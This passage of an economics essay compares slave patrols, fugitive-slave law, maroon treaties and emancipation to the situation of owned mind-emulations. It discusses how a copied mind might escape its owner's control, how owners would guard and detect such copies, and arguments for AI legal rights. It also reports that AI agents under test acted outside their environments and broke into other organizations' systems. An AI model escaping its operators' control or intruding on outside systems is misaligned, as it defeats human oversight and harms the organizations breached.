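Slaveholders shifted part of this expense to the public. According to The Saturday Evening Post's *Slave Patrols Didn’t Just Oppress Enslaved People* (2026), Virginians at first treated a runaway as the owner's private concern. As plantation farming spread, planters persuaded the colony to make controlling slaves' movements a public matter, and in 1727 the legislature ordered the militia to form slave patrols.

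Patrol duty was compulsory for most able-bodied white men in the South, and anyone who wanted to avoid it usually had to pay a fine or hire a substitute. The economist Jeffrey Hummel, in his entry at Econlib, calls this a tax in kind on small slaveholders and on whites who owned no slaves. He estimated from the fines that the patrollers' time was worth $4.5 million a year. That is only $1.10 to $1.40 per slave, but the patrollers often weren't the ones who benefited. Eighty-three North Carolinians petitioned their county in 1825 to excuse anyone who owned no slaves from patrol duty.

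An owner who pays for his own guards stops hiring them when another guard would cost more than the losses he would prevent. Suppose a night's patrol takes $20 worth of farmers' time and prevents $12 of losses. A slaveholder would not pay for it himself, but he would vote for it if his neighbors had to do the patrolling. Hummel adds that cheap enforcement made large slaveholders prefer force to rewards, which left the slaves worse off too.

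Patrol laws seem to have affected slave prices. Yanochik, Ewing and Thornton (2001) found in *A New Perspective on Antebellum Slavery* that prices were associated with both patrol statutes and manumission laws. This does not prove that patrols raised prices, since the states where slaves were most valuable may also have been the quickest to pass such laws.

### The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850

Patrols stopped at the state line, but the Constitution required free states to give up fugitives, and a federal law of 1793 let owners reclaim them through state or federal courts. In the 1820s and 1830s, northern states began passing "personal liberty laws", which gave accused runaways rights such as a jury trial. In 1842 the Supreme Court ruled that owners could seize fugitives themselves but that states did not have to help. Seven northern legislatures then forbade their officials to assist or closed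 their jails to slave catchers.

The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 had federal commissioners decide whether to return people accused of escaping slavery. To claim someone, an owner needed only an affidavit from an official in his home state. The accused could not testify or ask for a jury, and the commissioner earned $10 for returning a person and $5 for releasing one. Federal officers could order bystanders to help, and anyone who obstructed them faced a fine of up to $1,000 and up to six months in prison.

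Few slaves escaped from the Deep South, but its politicians had reason to support the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850. Hummel and Weingast argue that the risk of escape was pushing slavery out of the border states, whose votes protected it in the Senate. Between 1830 and 1860, the slave share of the population fell from 23 to 13 percent in Maryland and from 17.5 to under 10 percent in Missouri. Hummel and Weingast also think Southern congressmen used the vote on the Act to test whether enough Northerners would still support them on an unpopular measure.

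The debate over one rejected amendment shows how well the senators understood the economics. Thomas Pratt of Maryland proposed that the federal Treasury compensate owners whenever northern hostility kept them from recovering a slave. A Tennessee senator objected that this would free the slaves of the border states at public expense. An owner guaranteed full compensation would have no reason to guard his slaves or pursue those who escaped, and might welcome the escape of an aging one.

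*Fugitive Slave Renditions and the Proslavery Crisis of Confidence in Federalism, 1850–1860* (Wingert 2023) identifies 135 federal cases under the Act from digitized newspapers and court files, of which 107 ended in a return to slavery. The older standard count was 332 cases in ten years, most ending in the slave's return, and it led historians to believe that the Act worked much as its drafters intended. That count included some cases twice and included private kidnappings mistaken for official hearings. If 800 to 1,000 people escaped each year, as the census suggests, federal officials sent back little more than one in a hundred. Owners caught an unknown number of others without going to a commissioner.

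Recovery was also expensive. Black-led vigilance committees watched the commissioners' offices and alerted lawyers, who appeared for at least two-thirds of the accused and asked for delays. In 1850 a Virginian spent $1,450 to recover two people in Pennsylvania and then sold them for $1,500. In northern state courts, at least eighteen owners or their agents faced charges such as kidnapping or assault. Only about forty commissioners handled fugitive cases during the decade, and four of them ordered half of the returns. Where neighbors opposed the law, commissioners resigned, claimed to be busy or, in one case in Ohio, left town.

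### Slave prices before and after the Act

Even a law that brought few people back could have discouraged others from leaving. The economist Conor Lennon looked for this effect in slave prices. A simple before-and-after comparison would not work because slave prices were rising throughout the South in the 1850s. But the Act should have mattered most near the free states, where escape was easiest. If prices rose by 50 percent in the border states and by 30 percent in the Deep South, the border states gained about 15 percent relative to the Deep South, and the Act could be the reason. (These two rates are invented.)

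Lennon (2016), in *Slave Escape, Prices, and the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850*, estimated that the Act raised slave prices in the northern slave states by up to 35 percent relative to the southern ones. The result held up in placebo tests, which check whether a similar change appears if the Act is assigned a different date. After the Act, newspapers also carried fewer advertisements for runaways, and the rewards offered were smaller, which suggests that owners were less worried about escape.

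It is believable that the Act raised prices, but 35 percent looks too high as a typical figure. By the formula above, the Act would have had to remove a yearly escape chance of about 3 percent to raise a price that much. That is twice the estimate for prime-age men in Maryland, and the Act did not stop escapes altogether. Perhaps the census missed most escapes, or owners feared them more than their frequency justified. Something else may also have raised border prices in the 1850s.

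In a 2015 draft of the same paper, which used prices from probate records, Lennon reported that the price gap between the Upper and Deep South shrank by 23 to 27 percent after the Act. This is a different measure and probably implies a much smaller effect. If a man sold for $800 in Maryland and $1,000 in Mississippi, closing a quarter of the gap would add $50 to the Maryland price, or about 6 percent.

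### Maroons and their treaties

A runaway in the United States usually had to reach a free state to escape. In parts of the Caribbean and South America, runaways could escape to mountains or forest near the plantations, where they formed communities. Colonists called these runaways maroons.

In Jamaica, the maroons fought off British forces for years from the mountains of the interior. The colony made peace with the two main groups in 1739 and 1740. It recognized their freedom and their land, and in return they agreed to hand over new runaways and help put down slave revolts. The Dutch in Suriname reached similar agreements with the Ndyuka in 1760 and the Saramaka in 1762, and also promised them regular supplies of goods.

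Palmares, a group of settlements in northeastern Brazil, survived for most of the seventeenth century and had thousands of inhabitants. Its leader accepted Portuguese peace terms in 1678, but many of his people rejected them, and a colonial force destroyed the main settlement in 1694.

The treaties with the maroons gave planters a cheap way to prevent escape. A colony could not patrol the mountains, so it paid the maroons who lived there to do it. Once they had signed, they might send back a slave who ran to them, which worsened his outside option much as a pact among neighboring lords worsened a serf's.

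Few people seem to have escaped after the treaties. Mesopotamia, the Jamaican sugar estate, had seven permanent escapes, or about 3 per 10,000 slaves a year, the same as the American average in 1850. But the estate's records begin more than twenty years after the treaties, so we cannot tell from them how many people escaped before.

### Concessions and marks

An owner could also reduce the risk of escape by giving a slave a reason to stay. Instead of spending $35 a year on guards, he could give the slave the same value in pay, a garden or time to visit his wife on another farm. Hanson, on Overcoming Bias, notes that slaves with better chances of escape or sabotage more often controlled the details of their own work and kept some of what they earned. According to Econlib, the threat of escape sped up manumission in Delaware and Maryland. By 1860, 90 percent of black people in Delaware and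 half of those in Maryland were free.

These concessions make sense only if slaves weighed what they could get by leaving, and evidence from southern Africa suggests that they did. Bergemann, Brown and Fourie (2026) found in *Running Towards* that runaways in the British Cape Colony between 1830 and 1838 responded to changes in the labor market. Historians have usually described escape as a reaction to harsh treatment.

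A runaway also had to live somewhere without anyone recognizing him, and in the Americas skin color made this much harder. A British commission reported in 1823 that the law in Barbados presumed every black person to be a slave unless he could prove otherwise. White servants could not be identified by their skin color, and Barzel links this difference to the earlier end of white servitude.

Suppose that stopping and questioning a stranger costs 10 cents. If one black stranger in 100 is a runaway, catching one costs $10. If escaped servants look like everyone else and only one white stranger in 2,000 is a runaway, catching one costs $200. At that price an owner might as well let the servant go. (The figures are invented.)

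Skin color became less useful for identifying runaways as more black people were free. If half of the black strangers on a road are free, a patrol has to stop twice as many people to find each runaway as it would if none were. Free black people also hid fugitives and helped them on their way. *The Fugitive Slave Law*, a book chapter on the 1850 Act, quotes a Norfolk newspaper's complaint that hardly a week went by without news that northern ships with black crews had carried off one or more slaves.

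### Could a copy run?

A copied mind seems unable to flee, because whoever holds it controls the hardware it runs on and the network connections it might leave by. Hanson expects emulations to make both monitoring and preventing escape easier.

But a mind that is a file could leave in other ways. An employee could steal it, a careless host could leak it, or the copy could find a way to have itself moved. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that software agents under test had acted outside their test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. These incidents show that a computer system's operators do not always control what programs on it can reach, though they do not show that a copied mind could escape, because the agents were not emulations and reaching an outside system is much easier than staying there.

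The risk would also add up across copies. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of getting out in a year. With a thousand copies, the owner can almost forget about it. With a million, the chance that at least one gets out is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 percent

A Maryland planter lost about $1,000 when an enslaved man escaped. The owner of an escaped copy could start another from the template, so the formula for slave prices hardly applies. The owner would lose mainly because other people now had the file. If an owner's million copies each earned $1 a day above running costs because nobody else could offer that mind, they would bring in $365 million a year. If rivals with the leaked file then forced the owner to halve this margin, the loss would be about $180 million a year.

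An owner of copied minds would have good reason to spend heavily on security, and the cost per copy would be low. A budget of $10 million a year, spread over a million copies, comes to $10 each. Slave patrols had to cover every county where slaves lived, but one secure data center could hold the whole copied workforce.

The threat of escape would give copies less bargaining power than it gave enslaved people. A planter might give a garden to an enslaved man who was likely to run, because losing him was expensive. An owner of copies could spend that money on security instead and replace any copy that seemed restless. The replacement would come from the same template, though, and would probably grow restless for the same reasons. If most copies did, the owner would have to treat them better or choose a different person to copy.

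A runaway copy would also need hardware and someone to pay for the electricity. A free host could let it work for its keep, as employers in Pennsylvania did for fugitives from Maryland. A thief would more likely make it work for him, perhaps in secret, so the copy would only have changed masters. The copies it left behind would still be unfree.

Hosts could recognize a fugitive more reliably than any slave patrol. They might compare each new arrival with a list of owned templates. A close match would identify the person whose mind was copied, whereas skin color only put someone in a large group. The check would work less well if other copies of the same person were legally free, because a fugitive could claim to be one of them. The host would then need records of where each copy had come from.

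Whether hosts made such checks would depend on the law where they operated. A country that refused to return copies could be a refuge, as the northern states were, and an agreement among countries to return them could close it off, as the Jamaican treaties closed off the mountains. An owner would also find recovery harder than a slaveholder did, because a host that returned a copy could keep a duplicate, and the owner might never find out.

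## Slavery, invention and industry in the American South, Britain and Russia

Guards and patrols cost slaveholders money every year. Economists have long suspected that slavery also slowed growth by discouraging people from finding better ways to work. Even a small effect would add up. If a free economy and a slave economy start equally rich, and the free one grows by 1.5 percent a year while the slave one grows by 1 percent, the free one will be 64 percent richer after a century.

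### Why slavery might discourage invention

Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* that slaves seldom invented anything. If a slave suggested a way to save labor, Smith thought, his master would take it for laziness and might punish him. The Irish economist John Elliott Cairnes argued in 1862 that slaves worked reluctantly and without much skill, so owners could use them profitably only for a few simple crops on rich soil. In the 1960s the historian Eugene Genovese argued that slavery had kept the South from industrializing, because planters cared more about land, slaves and social standing than about machines, and because Southern factories had few customers when slaves could buy almost nothing.

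Slavery may also have diverted savings from mills and railroads, because rising slave prices could make planters save less. Suppose a planter wants to leave his children $50,000. If the value of his slaves rises from $30,000 to $45,000, he needs to save only another $5,000 instead of $20,000, and the South gets fewer mills and railroads. Buying a slave from a neighbor does not in itself use up the region's savings, because the neighbor can build a mill with the money. In 1860 slaves were worth about $750 each on average, for a total of $3 billion, which was nearly three-quarters of a year's output for the whole United States.

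According to Heblich, Redding and Voth's *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution* (2023), the economic historian Gavin Wright accepts that slave wealth helped Southern banks and railroads to grow, but thinks it held back labor-saving machinery in agriculture. A Northern farmer who could not hire enough hands at harvest had good reason to buy a reaper, while a planter could buy more slaves. Planters as a group would also have lost money on any machine that replaced field hands, because the price of slaves would have fallen, but a single planter would have gained by using it before his neighbors did. Nobody sold a practical cotton-picking machine until the 1940s, so technical difficulty probably mattered more than slaveholders' reluctance.

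Wright also points out that a planter could move his wealth. A farmer whose money was in land gained when a new town, school or railroad made that land more valuable. A planter could take his slaves to better soil further west, so he had less reason to pay for these things.

### Seeds, ironworks and Southern incomes

Planters accepted some improvements. They spent money on better cotton seed, which planters and breeders had developed, and this shows that owners had a reason to innovate. That is consistent with Smith, whose point was about the slaves' incentives. Domar thought that American planters must have used better techniques and more capital than slaveholders in Latin America or serf owners in Russia, yet they defended slavery more fiercely.

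Owners also used slaves in industry. At the Tredegar Iron Works in Richmond, Virginia, Joseph Anderson trained slaves for skilled jobs in the 1840s and dismissed the white workers who went on strike over it in 1847. Forced labor in industry was common in eastern Europe too. Klein and Ogilvie report that Bohemian lords used serfs to make textiles, iron and glass, but think serfdom reduced innovation and investment in skills. In Russia, nobles owned 5 percent of private factories in the 1720s and 20 percent by 1773, according to *Bondage*.

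Tredegar was unusual, though. Allen, Chen and Naidu estimate in *The Economic Geography of American Slavery* (2025) that only 77,000 of 1.94 million enslaved workers aged 16 to 50, about 4 percent, were in manufacturing in 1860. The census did not record slaves' occupations, so they assigned all slaves to their owner's line of business, which would miss a man whom a planter had hired out to an ironworks. But even twice that share would be small. The economic historian Claudia Goldin argued that owners did better by sending slaves to the cotton fields, because slaves produced much more than free workers in agriculture but only about as much in towns. Her explanation does not depend on slaves being bad at factory work.

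Southern incomes also grew quickly. By the estimates that Fogel and Engerman used, income per person (counting slaves) grew by 1.7 percent a year in the South between 1840 and 1860, compared with 1.3 percent in the North. In 1860 it was $103 in the South and $141 in the North, but income per free person was slightly higher in the South. Much of the growth came from foreign demand for cotton, and a region can get richer for decades by selling more of one crop without getting better at making anything else. Wright argues that Southern growth would have slowed when demand for cotton did.

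Comparing places close to each other avoids some of these difficulties, because soil and climate hardly change at a state border. Alexis de Tocqueville compared the two banks of the Ohio River in the 1830s. Allen and colleagues cite a modern version by Hoyt Bleakley and Paul Rhode, who found that the slave side of the border had cheaper land, higher wages for free workers and fewer free white people. Free people seem to have wanted extra pay to live there. This is good evidence that slavery hurt the economy of the border states, but it cannot show what slavery did in Mississippi, where cotton earned far more.

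In recent work, Wright argues that slavery was central to Atlantic trade in the eighteenth century, but that in the nineteenth it enriched slaveholders, left the South poorer and did little for the American economy as a whole. He thinks family farms could have grown the cotton, and that a free South would have attracted more immigrants and built more towns and schools. This view fits the evidence from the border and allows for the high incomes of free Southerners, but it depends on a comparison with a hypothetical free South.

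### Slave wealth in British industry

British owners kept most of their slaves overseas, so they could bring home the profits without slavery shaping the local economy. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that profits from the triangular trade helped pay for the Industrial Revolution. In this trade, British ships took manufactured goods to Africa, captives to the Americas, and sugar and other plantation crops back to Britain.

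Critics replied that the profits were too small. By conventional estimates, profits from the slave trade itself were around 0.5 percent of Britain's national income. The economic historian Barbara Solow answered that profits from owning slaves were ten times larger, at about 5 percent of national income. Britain invested only a small part of its income at the time, so these profits equaled roughly 80 percent of domestic investment. Other historians doubt that West Indian planters made much money.

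Heblich and colleagues avoid some of this dispute by comparing places within Britain. When Parliament abolished slavery in 1833, it compensated the owners, and the records of their claims show who held slaves and where these slaveholders lived. Eight of the fifteen founders of a large Bristol cotton mill appear in the records. Because rich places might have produced both slaveholders and factories, Heblich and colleagues looked for differences in slave wealth that had arisen by chance.

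When bad winds delayed a slave ship, water ran out, disease spread and more captives died. The trader lost money and was less likely to stay in the business. Heblich and colleagues used this effect of the weather to compare the places where traders had their ancestral homes. Places whose traders had lost fewer captives had more slaveholder wealth in 1833. They also had more manufacturing workers, more cotton mills and higher property values. These places did not differ significantly from others in records from before Britain entered the slave trade.

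To estimate the national effect, they built a model in which slaveholders invested part of their wealth at home, mostly near where they lived. It shows how much slave wealth changed incomes by 1833:

| | Britain as a whole | Places most involved in slavery |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | +3.5 percent | more than +40 percent |
| Capitalists' income | +11 percent | more than +100 percent |
| Landowners' income | just under −1 percent | just over −7 percent |

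Without the extra 3.5 percent from slavery, Britain would have been about ten years behind at the growth rates of the time. That is a large effect, but a good deal smaller than Williams claimed. The estimate may be too high, because families that did well in the slave trade could have passed on business contacts and commercial skill as well as money.

The gain came from transferring profits, which could pay for mills in Lancashire even if planters in Jamaica invented nothing. Coercion could therefore slow progress on the plantations while speeding it up in the country that received the profits.

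### What Russia gained by freeing its serfs

Russia freed its serfs in 1861, after losing the Crimean War. By then only 43 percent of rural people in European Russia were serfs, and the share ranged from 0.1 percent in Arkhangelsk province to 83 percent in Mogilev. In *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2017) used these differences to test whether provinces with more serfs improved more after 1861, allowing for how fast each province had been developing before.

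They found that abolition raised the grain harvest per seed sown by 16.5 percent in an average province, equal to 39 years of ordinary progress. Industrial output rose by 48 percent. Army recruits from private estates who were born after the reform were 1.35 centimeters taller than those born before it, which suggests they ate better as children.

Markevich and Zhuravskaya attribute much of the improvement in farming to the end of what economists call the ratchet effect, in which a boss responds to good results by demanding more. In an invented example, a serf family grows 40 sacks of grain a year and pays its lord 10. It could grow 50 by draining a field, but the work would take effort that the family values at 15 sacks. If the lord raises his demand to 20 sacks after the first good harvest, the family gains only 10 sacks in total and is worse off for having done the work. If the payment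 stays at 10, the family is better off after two harvests.

The 1861 reform fixed what former serfs owed. In most provinces, landlords had been unable to commit to stable payments, and productivity rose only there. This supports the ratchet explanation, because emancipation changed little where landlords already kept their demands steady. The land reform that followed canceled nearly half of the gain. It gave the land to village communes, many of which periodically redistributed it among households, so a family that improved its field could lose it to a neighbor.

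The size of these effects is uncertain. In the 2017 draft, Markevich and Zhuravskaya calculated that Russia would have been about 50 percent richer by 1913 if it had freed the serfs in 1820. In a VoxEU column, *Serfdom and Russian economic development*, they estimated that it would have been about twice as rich, with industrial output 60 percent higher. Such calculations extend a one-time change over many decades, so small differences in the starting estimate change the result a great deal. In the published article (2018), they write that the former serf provinces only partly caught up with the others.

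### Why output fell in the South and emancipation was still a gain

Agricultural output in the American slave states was 33 percent lower in 1880 than in 1860. Some of the decline probably came from the Civil War, but the economic historians Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch attributed it mainly to freed people choosing to work less. Hornbeck and Logan still find a large economic gain from emancipation, because they count the costs that enslaved people had borne.

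They assume that an enslaved person cost the owner $60 a year, half for upkeep and half as the yearly equivalent of the purchase price. The table shows the yearly gain under three estimates of what slavery cost the enslaved person.

| How they value a year of slavery | Cost to the enslaved person | Yearly gain from emancipation | Share of US output in 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay that would have attracted free people to gang work | $100 | $160 million | 3.8 percent |
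| The same, plus payment for the hours outside work | $180 | $480 million | 11.5 percent |
| How much people pay to avoid a risk of death | $420 | $1.44 billion | 35 percent |

The last row uses research suggesting that people value their lives at roughly 150 times their yearly income. For a free Southern farm worker earning $40 a year, that is $6,000, and 7 percent interest on that is $420 a year. Being enslaved is different from dying, and Hornbeck and Logan admit that this method could overstate or understate the cost of slavery.

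By this accounting, an invention can make a country worse off. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fiber from seeds, made it profitable to put more enslaved people to work on cotton. Even in the first row, each additional enslaved person produced about $60 of output a year and bore $100 in costs.

Allen and colleagues reach a different conclusion about output. In their model of the 1860 economy, emancipation raises total output by 9.1 percent. Agriculture shrinks by 5.4 percent, but manufacturing grows by 26.5 percent and services by 21 percent, because freed people leave the cotton fields and many move north. In Hornbeck and Logan's analysis, freed people instead go on earning the income of a Southern farm worker. In reality most freed people stayed in the South for decades, and Allen and colleagues note that the war, violence and laws restricting black workers' movement were probably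 obstacles. The 9.1 percent is best read as what the country could have gained without those obstacles.

They also estimate that owners would have had to pay slaves about thirteen times as much to get them to do the same work in the same places by choice. Being able to choose how hard to work accounts for a gain of 361 percent, keeping all earnings adds 81 percent to that, and choosing one's job and location adds another 55 percent. Both studies count the gain from moving people out of slavery while technology stays the same, so neither measures whether slavery slowed invention.

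### When an owner would free his workers

Domar's rule, that an owner frees his slaves only if the extra output is worth more than the extra pay, can be written as

Pf − Ps > Wf − Ws

Pf is what a free worker produces, Ps is what a slave produces, Wf is the free wage, and Ws is the cost of keeping a slave. The owner can refuse free labor even when it would make the country richer, because he counts only his own share.

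People once expected progress to end slavery, because free workers' motivation would matter more as tools advanced. Domar agreed that the gap in output between free workers and slaves would probably grow. But progress also tends to raise wages, while the cost of keeping a slave need not change. The figures below are invented.

| | Pf | Ps | Extra output | Wf | Ws | Extra pay | Does the owner free them? |
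|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 40 | No |
| New tools double everyone's output and free wages | 200 | 160 | 40 | 120 | 20 | 100 | No |
| New work needs care that slaves will not give | 200 | 80 | 120 | 120 | 20 | 100 | Yes |
| Population grows without progress | 100 | 80 | 20 | 35 | 20 | 15 | Yes |

In the second row, progress gives the owner more reason to keep his slaves. Domar's example was the cotton gin. He thought a switch from crops to sheep in medieval England might have had the opposite effect, since a few shepherds could replace many farm workers and the surplus workers would have lowered wages. But he found no evidence that sheep farming had expanded in the century after the Black Death. In the last row, slaves gain their freedom because free workers have become nearly as cheap. Domar wrote that the slaves "become free provided they stay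 poor."

Politics forced the owners to accept both of the emancipations above. The American one came with the slaveholders' defeat in war, and the tsar freed the Russian serfs after Russia had lost a war.

### Would owners of copies still invent?

Employers buy machines to save labor, so cheap labor makes machines less attractive. If a new program would save 1,000 hours of work, an employer who pays people $30 an hour would spend up to $30,000 on it, but one whose copies cost $1 an hour would spend at most $1,000. (The figures in this part are also invented.) The second employer might start more copies instead, as a planter might buy more enslaved people.

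But a large owner would gain from an improvement on every copy at once. If he runs a million copies at $10 a day each, making them 1 percent cheaper to run saves him $36.5 million a year. He would also have less to fear from machines than a planter, whose wealth was in his slaves. Most copies would cost almost nothing to make, so if ordinary software became able to do the same work, only a rare template would lose value.

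Copies could also do the inventing, which would change the argument more. Suppose a free engineer has a 10 percent chance of solving a certain problem in a year, and an owned copy of her, who would get nothing for solving it, has only a 2 percent chance. The chance that at least one of fifty owned copies succeeds is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64 percent

So a large number of copies could more than make up for poor motivation. But this assumes that the copies' chances of success are independent. Copies of one engineer would tend to try the same ideas and miss the same ones, so the chance that at least one succeeds would be lower, and an owner would do better with copies of several different people.

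In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein use the history of unfree labor to argue that AI workers should have legal rights because this would benefit humans. They propose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that can do the work humans do, should be able to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm it. Their proposal concerns AGI rather than emulations.

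Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems to have some goals of their own, so a system that could keep part of its earnings would have reason to work hard and invent, while one whose owner took everything would have reason to shirk. Owners would also misplace talent, since a company would not let its best model work for a competitor even if the model could do more good there. The effect on invention matters most for growth, because in the economic models Salib and Goldstein describe, AI raises growth only modestly if it does little research but explosively if it does a lot.

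The Russian evidence supports Salib and Goldstein, because serfs who could keep the gains from better farming seem to have farmed better. The American evidence is mixed, since output fell after emancipation. The gain that Hornbeck and Logan find would carry over to AI systems only if those systems could suffer as enslaved people did, which Salib and Goldstein's argument does not assume. An AI system might also do good research without pay if its training had made it want to. Emulations would have human motives, so the argument from incentives fits them better than it fits the systems Salib and Goldstein have in mind.

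Their proposal would leave humans worse off at first. If AI workers consumed half of all resources, as they imagine, humans would come out ahead only once the economy was more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been. That would take about 36 years if rights raised yearly growth from 3 to 5 percent, and about 143 years if they raised it from 3 to 3.5 percent. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, because no one has measured how much rights would change an AI system's inventiveness.

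In response to some other objections, Salib and Goldstein argue that companies could still profit from building AI systems by taking a share of their earnings, and that governments could tax the wealth AI workers accumulate. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue separately that AGIs and humans with conflicting goals could end up in violent conflict, and they think rights would reduce that danger by giving both sides more to gain from trade. The forum post *AI welfare vs. AI rights* starts from the interests of AI systems and compares their present legal position to slavery, since people own them and control what they do.

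Workers can have a reason to invent without being promised freedom. Russian landlords who kept their demands steady seem to have avoided much of the harm, and Roman masters let slaves build up savings. An owner could likewise promise a copy a fixed share of what its ideas earned. But this promise, like a promise of freedom, would mean little unless a court would enforce it. A copy that could go to court would already have one of the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose.

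## Whether subsistence wages would make owning emulations pointless

Copies would need courts less if nobody gained by owning them. Hanson thinks an owner would gain very little, because cheap copying would push the wages of free copies down until they barely covered the cost of running a mind. Owning a copy would then save an employer almost nothing compared with hiring one.

### How copying would lower wages

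The earliest version of the argument, in Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994), concerns a contract lawyer who has become an "upload", his word at the time for an emulation. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't care whether there are more people like her, so she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living on a lawyer's wage. If that wage is well above the lowest she would accept, she agrees even if the copy has to buy its own computer with a loan.

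When a lawyer copies herself, each copy adds a lawyer to the market, and the wage falls. She keeps making copies until the wage reaches the lowest she will accept. Lawyers with higher minimums lose their jobs, and a large share of all contract lawyers may end up as copies of her. Her copies could also borrow money to train for other trades, so wages would fall there too. Hanson's argument works with only a few people like her, as long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up.

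He admits that few productive people today would work for a bare living. But the few willing to do so could multiply fastest, and lenders would seek them out because their copies would be the most likely to repay. He does not expect uploads to become as poor as possible, since a family of copies that invested well would eventually outgrow one that copied itself recklessly.

In an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson described the wage for each type of job as a sum:

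wage = cost of running the hardware + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job

If hardware costs $10 a year and each copy's share of the training cost is $1 a year, the wage is $11 plus any premium needed to persuade capable people to be copied, which is small if they are keen.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 humans have competing copies and technicians have found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. He also expects most extra pay for talent to disappear. In a passage that Caplan quotes in his review on Econlib, Hanson says employers could copy the most skilled emulation as easily as any other, so they would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than we do. In the same passage, he assumes that enough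 emulations are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs and that they have not organized to avoid competing with each other.

Caplan accepts most of this. After a conversation with Hanson, he wrote on Econlib that intelligent machines would vastly outnumber humans and earn only subsistence wages. He and Hanson disagree about who would own the machines.

An owner would care a great deal how far above subsistence wages settled. A reviewer of Hanson's book asked whether he meant 50 percent above or 1 percent. Hanson guessed that 10 percent would be typical, with some variation between individuals.

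Wages might also take a long time to fall to subsistence. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that human wages would tend to fall if companies could add AI workers faster than factories and equipment, but that technical progress could hold wages up by making labor more productive. It predicts that this protection would weaken over the long run, when land and energy become the limits.

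### Domar's overpopulated society

The argument that low wages lead to freedom comes from Domar, who wrote that slaves "become free provided they stay poor" once population growth has made free workers nearly as cheap as slaves. He hoped that free workers would also be less trouble and more productive.

In Domar's account, landowners can free their slaves once land becomes scarce, because rents will then support a class of people who do not work. The owners of land and power plants might be in the same position in an emulation economy, since every free copy would have to pay for space and electricity.

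Hanson applies the same reasoning to ems. He told io9 that supply and demand determine wages but not whether ems would be slaves or citizens. He relied on history for the second question, because high wages had attracted slavers.

The history is less clear than this suggests. Domar's best example was western Europe around 1300, where serfdom was declining while growing numbers of people had no land. He had no data on prices or rents to show that this was why lords freed their serfs.

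The British Caribbean offers some support for the idea that subsistence wages can make owning workers pointless. When Britain abolished slavery in 1834, the law turned slaves into "apprentices", who still owed their former owners three-quarters of their working time. According to Discovering Bristol's *The end of slavery*, planters in Antigua and Bermuda realized that paying a daily wage was cheaper than feeding and housing apprentices. Both colonies skipped apprenticeship and freed their slaves at once.

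Freed people were less likely to have to accept a planter's wage if they could get land. Country Studies' *Caribbean Islands* reports that the number of black freeholders in Jamaica rose from 2,014 in 1838 to more than 50,000 in 1859. In Barbados, where land was scarcer and more expensive, the number of small freeholders rose only from 1,110 in 1844 to 3,537 in 1859. Jamaica also had many more people, so the figures exaggerate the difference.

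Russian serfdom is evidence against the idea that population growth soon makes bondage worthless. In *On the Profitability of Russian Serfdom*, Domar and Machina (1984) tested the claim, popular among Russian Marxists, that serfdom had stopped being profitable before the tsar abolished it in 1861. They modeled the effects of population growth and other changes, and estimated serf prices in different regions. The claim fit the evidence only in Lithuania, so Russian serfs were generally still worth owning two centuries after the law of 1649.

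### Minimum wages and hidden copies

People who dislike subsistence wages may want to raise them by law, through a minimum wage or a limit on copying. Hanson warned against this in the Overcoming Bias post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*. He quoted the economist Paul Krugman, who explained Russian serfdom much as Domar did. If ems cost $10 a year and earn $100, Hanson argued, many people will be tempted to copy ordinary ems against their will into secret computers and torture them into working. To find these copies, the authorities might have to keep inspecting every object that could house a computer. He thought it far more robust to let wages fall until there was little to gain from enslaving ems.

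Enforcement would become harder. Suppose inspectors have a 1 in 20 chance of finding any given hidden copy within a year, and the only penalty is a fine. To deter a slaveholder, the fine must be at least twenty times what the slaveholder saves in a year.

| Market wage | Saved by enslaving one copy for a year | Fine needed per copy | Fine for a host hiding 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 | $1 | $20 | $200,000 |
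| $100 | $90 | $1,800 | $18 million |

But an employer who wanted to evade a minimum wage would not usually need to torture anyone. Hanson also told io9 that business people would evade it with hidden copies of themselves. Those copies might work willingly for $11, and his argument about wages assumes that plenty of capable people would. An employer who secretly hired one would save $89 a year, only $1 less than by holding a slave.

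The main attraction of a slave would be that a copy kept from contacting anyone outside could not threaten to report its owner and claim missing wages, as an underpaid worker could. So a high minimum wage would probably produce a great deal of illegal work and some slavery, and Hanson gives no reason to think that slavery would be more common.

### Guarding costs and the wage gap

Domar counted extra supervision as part of the cost of keeping a slave. If owned and hired copies do equally good work, owning is cheaper than hiring when

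wage − upkeep > guarding cost per copy

Copying would lower wages towards upkeep, reducing what an owner could gain from an emulation, but it would also spread the cost of a secure data center over more copies. Neither Hanson's argument nor Domar's establishes whether the gain or the security cost per copy would fall faster, so the figures below are invented, except for the percentages from Hanson and his reviewer.

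Suppose it costs $10 a year to run a copy and $10 million a year to secure a data center, however many copies it holds. Monitoring software uses 20 cents' worth of computing per copy each year. Guarding then costs $10.20 a year per copy at a firm with a million copies, and 30 cents at a firm with 100 million.

If free copies earn 10 percent above running costs, as Hanson guessed, the smaller firm saves $1 per copy in wages by owning but spends $10.20 on guarding, so it would do much better to hire. The larger firm also saves $1 per copy but spends only 30 cents on guarding, so it gains $70 million a year by owning. The table shows the results for other wages.

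| Wage above running cost | Yearly gain per copy from owning, firm with 1 million | Yearly gain per copy from owning, firm with 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent ($0.10) | −$10.10 | −$0.20 |
| 10 percent ($1) | −$9.20 | $0.70 |
| 50 percent ($5) | −$5.20 | $4.70 |
| 300 percent ($30), the top of the range in *The Age of Em* | $19.80 | $29.70 |

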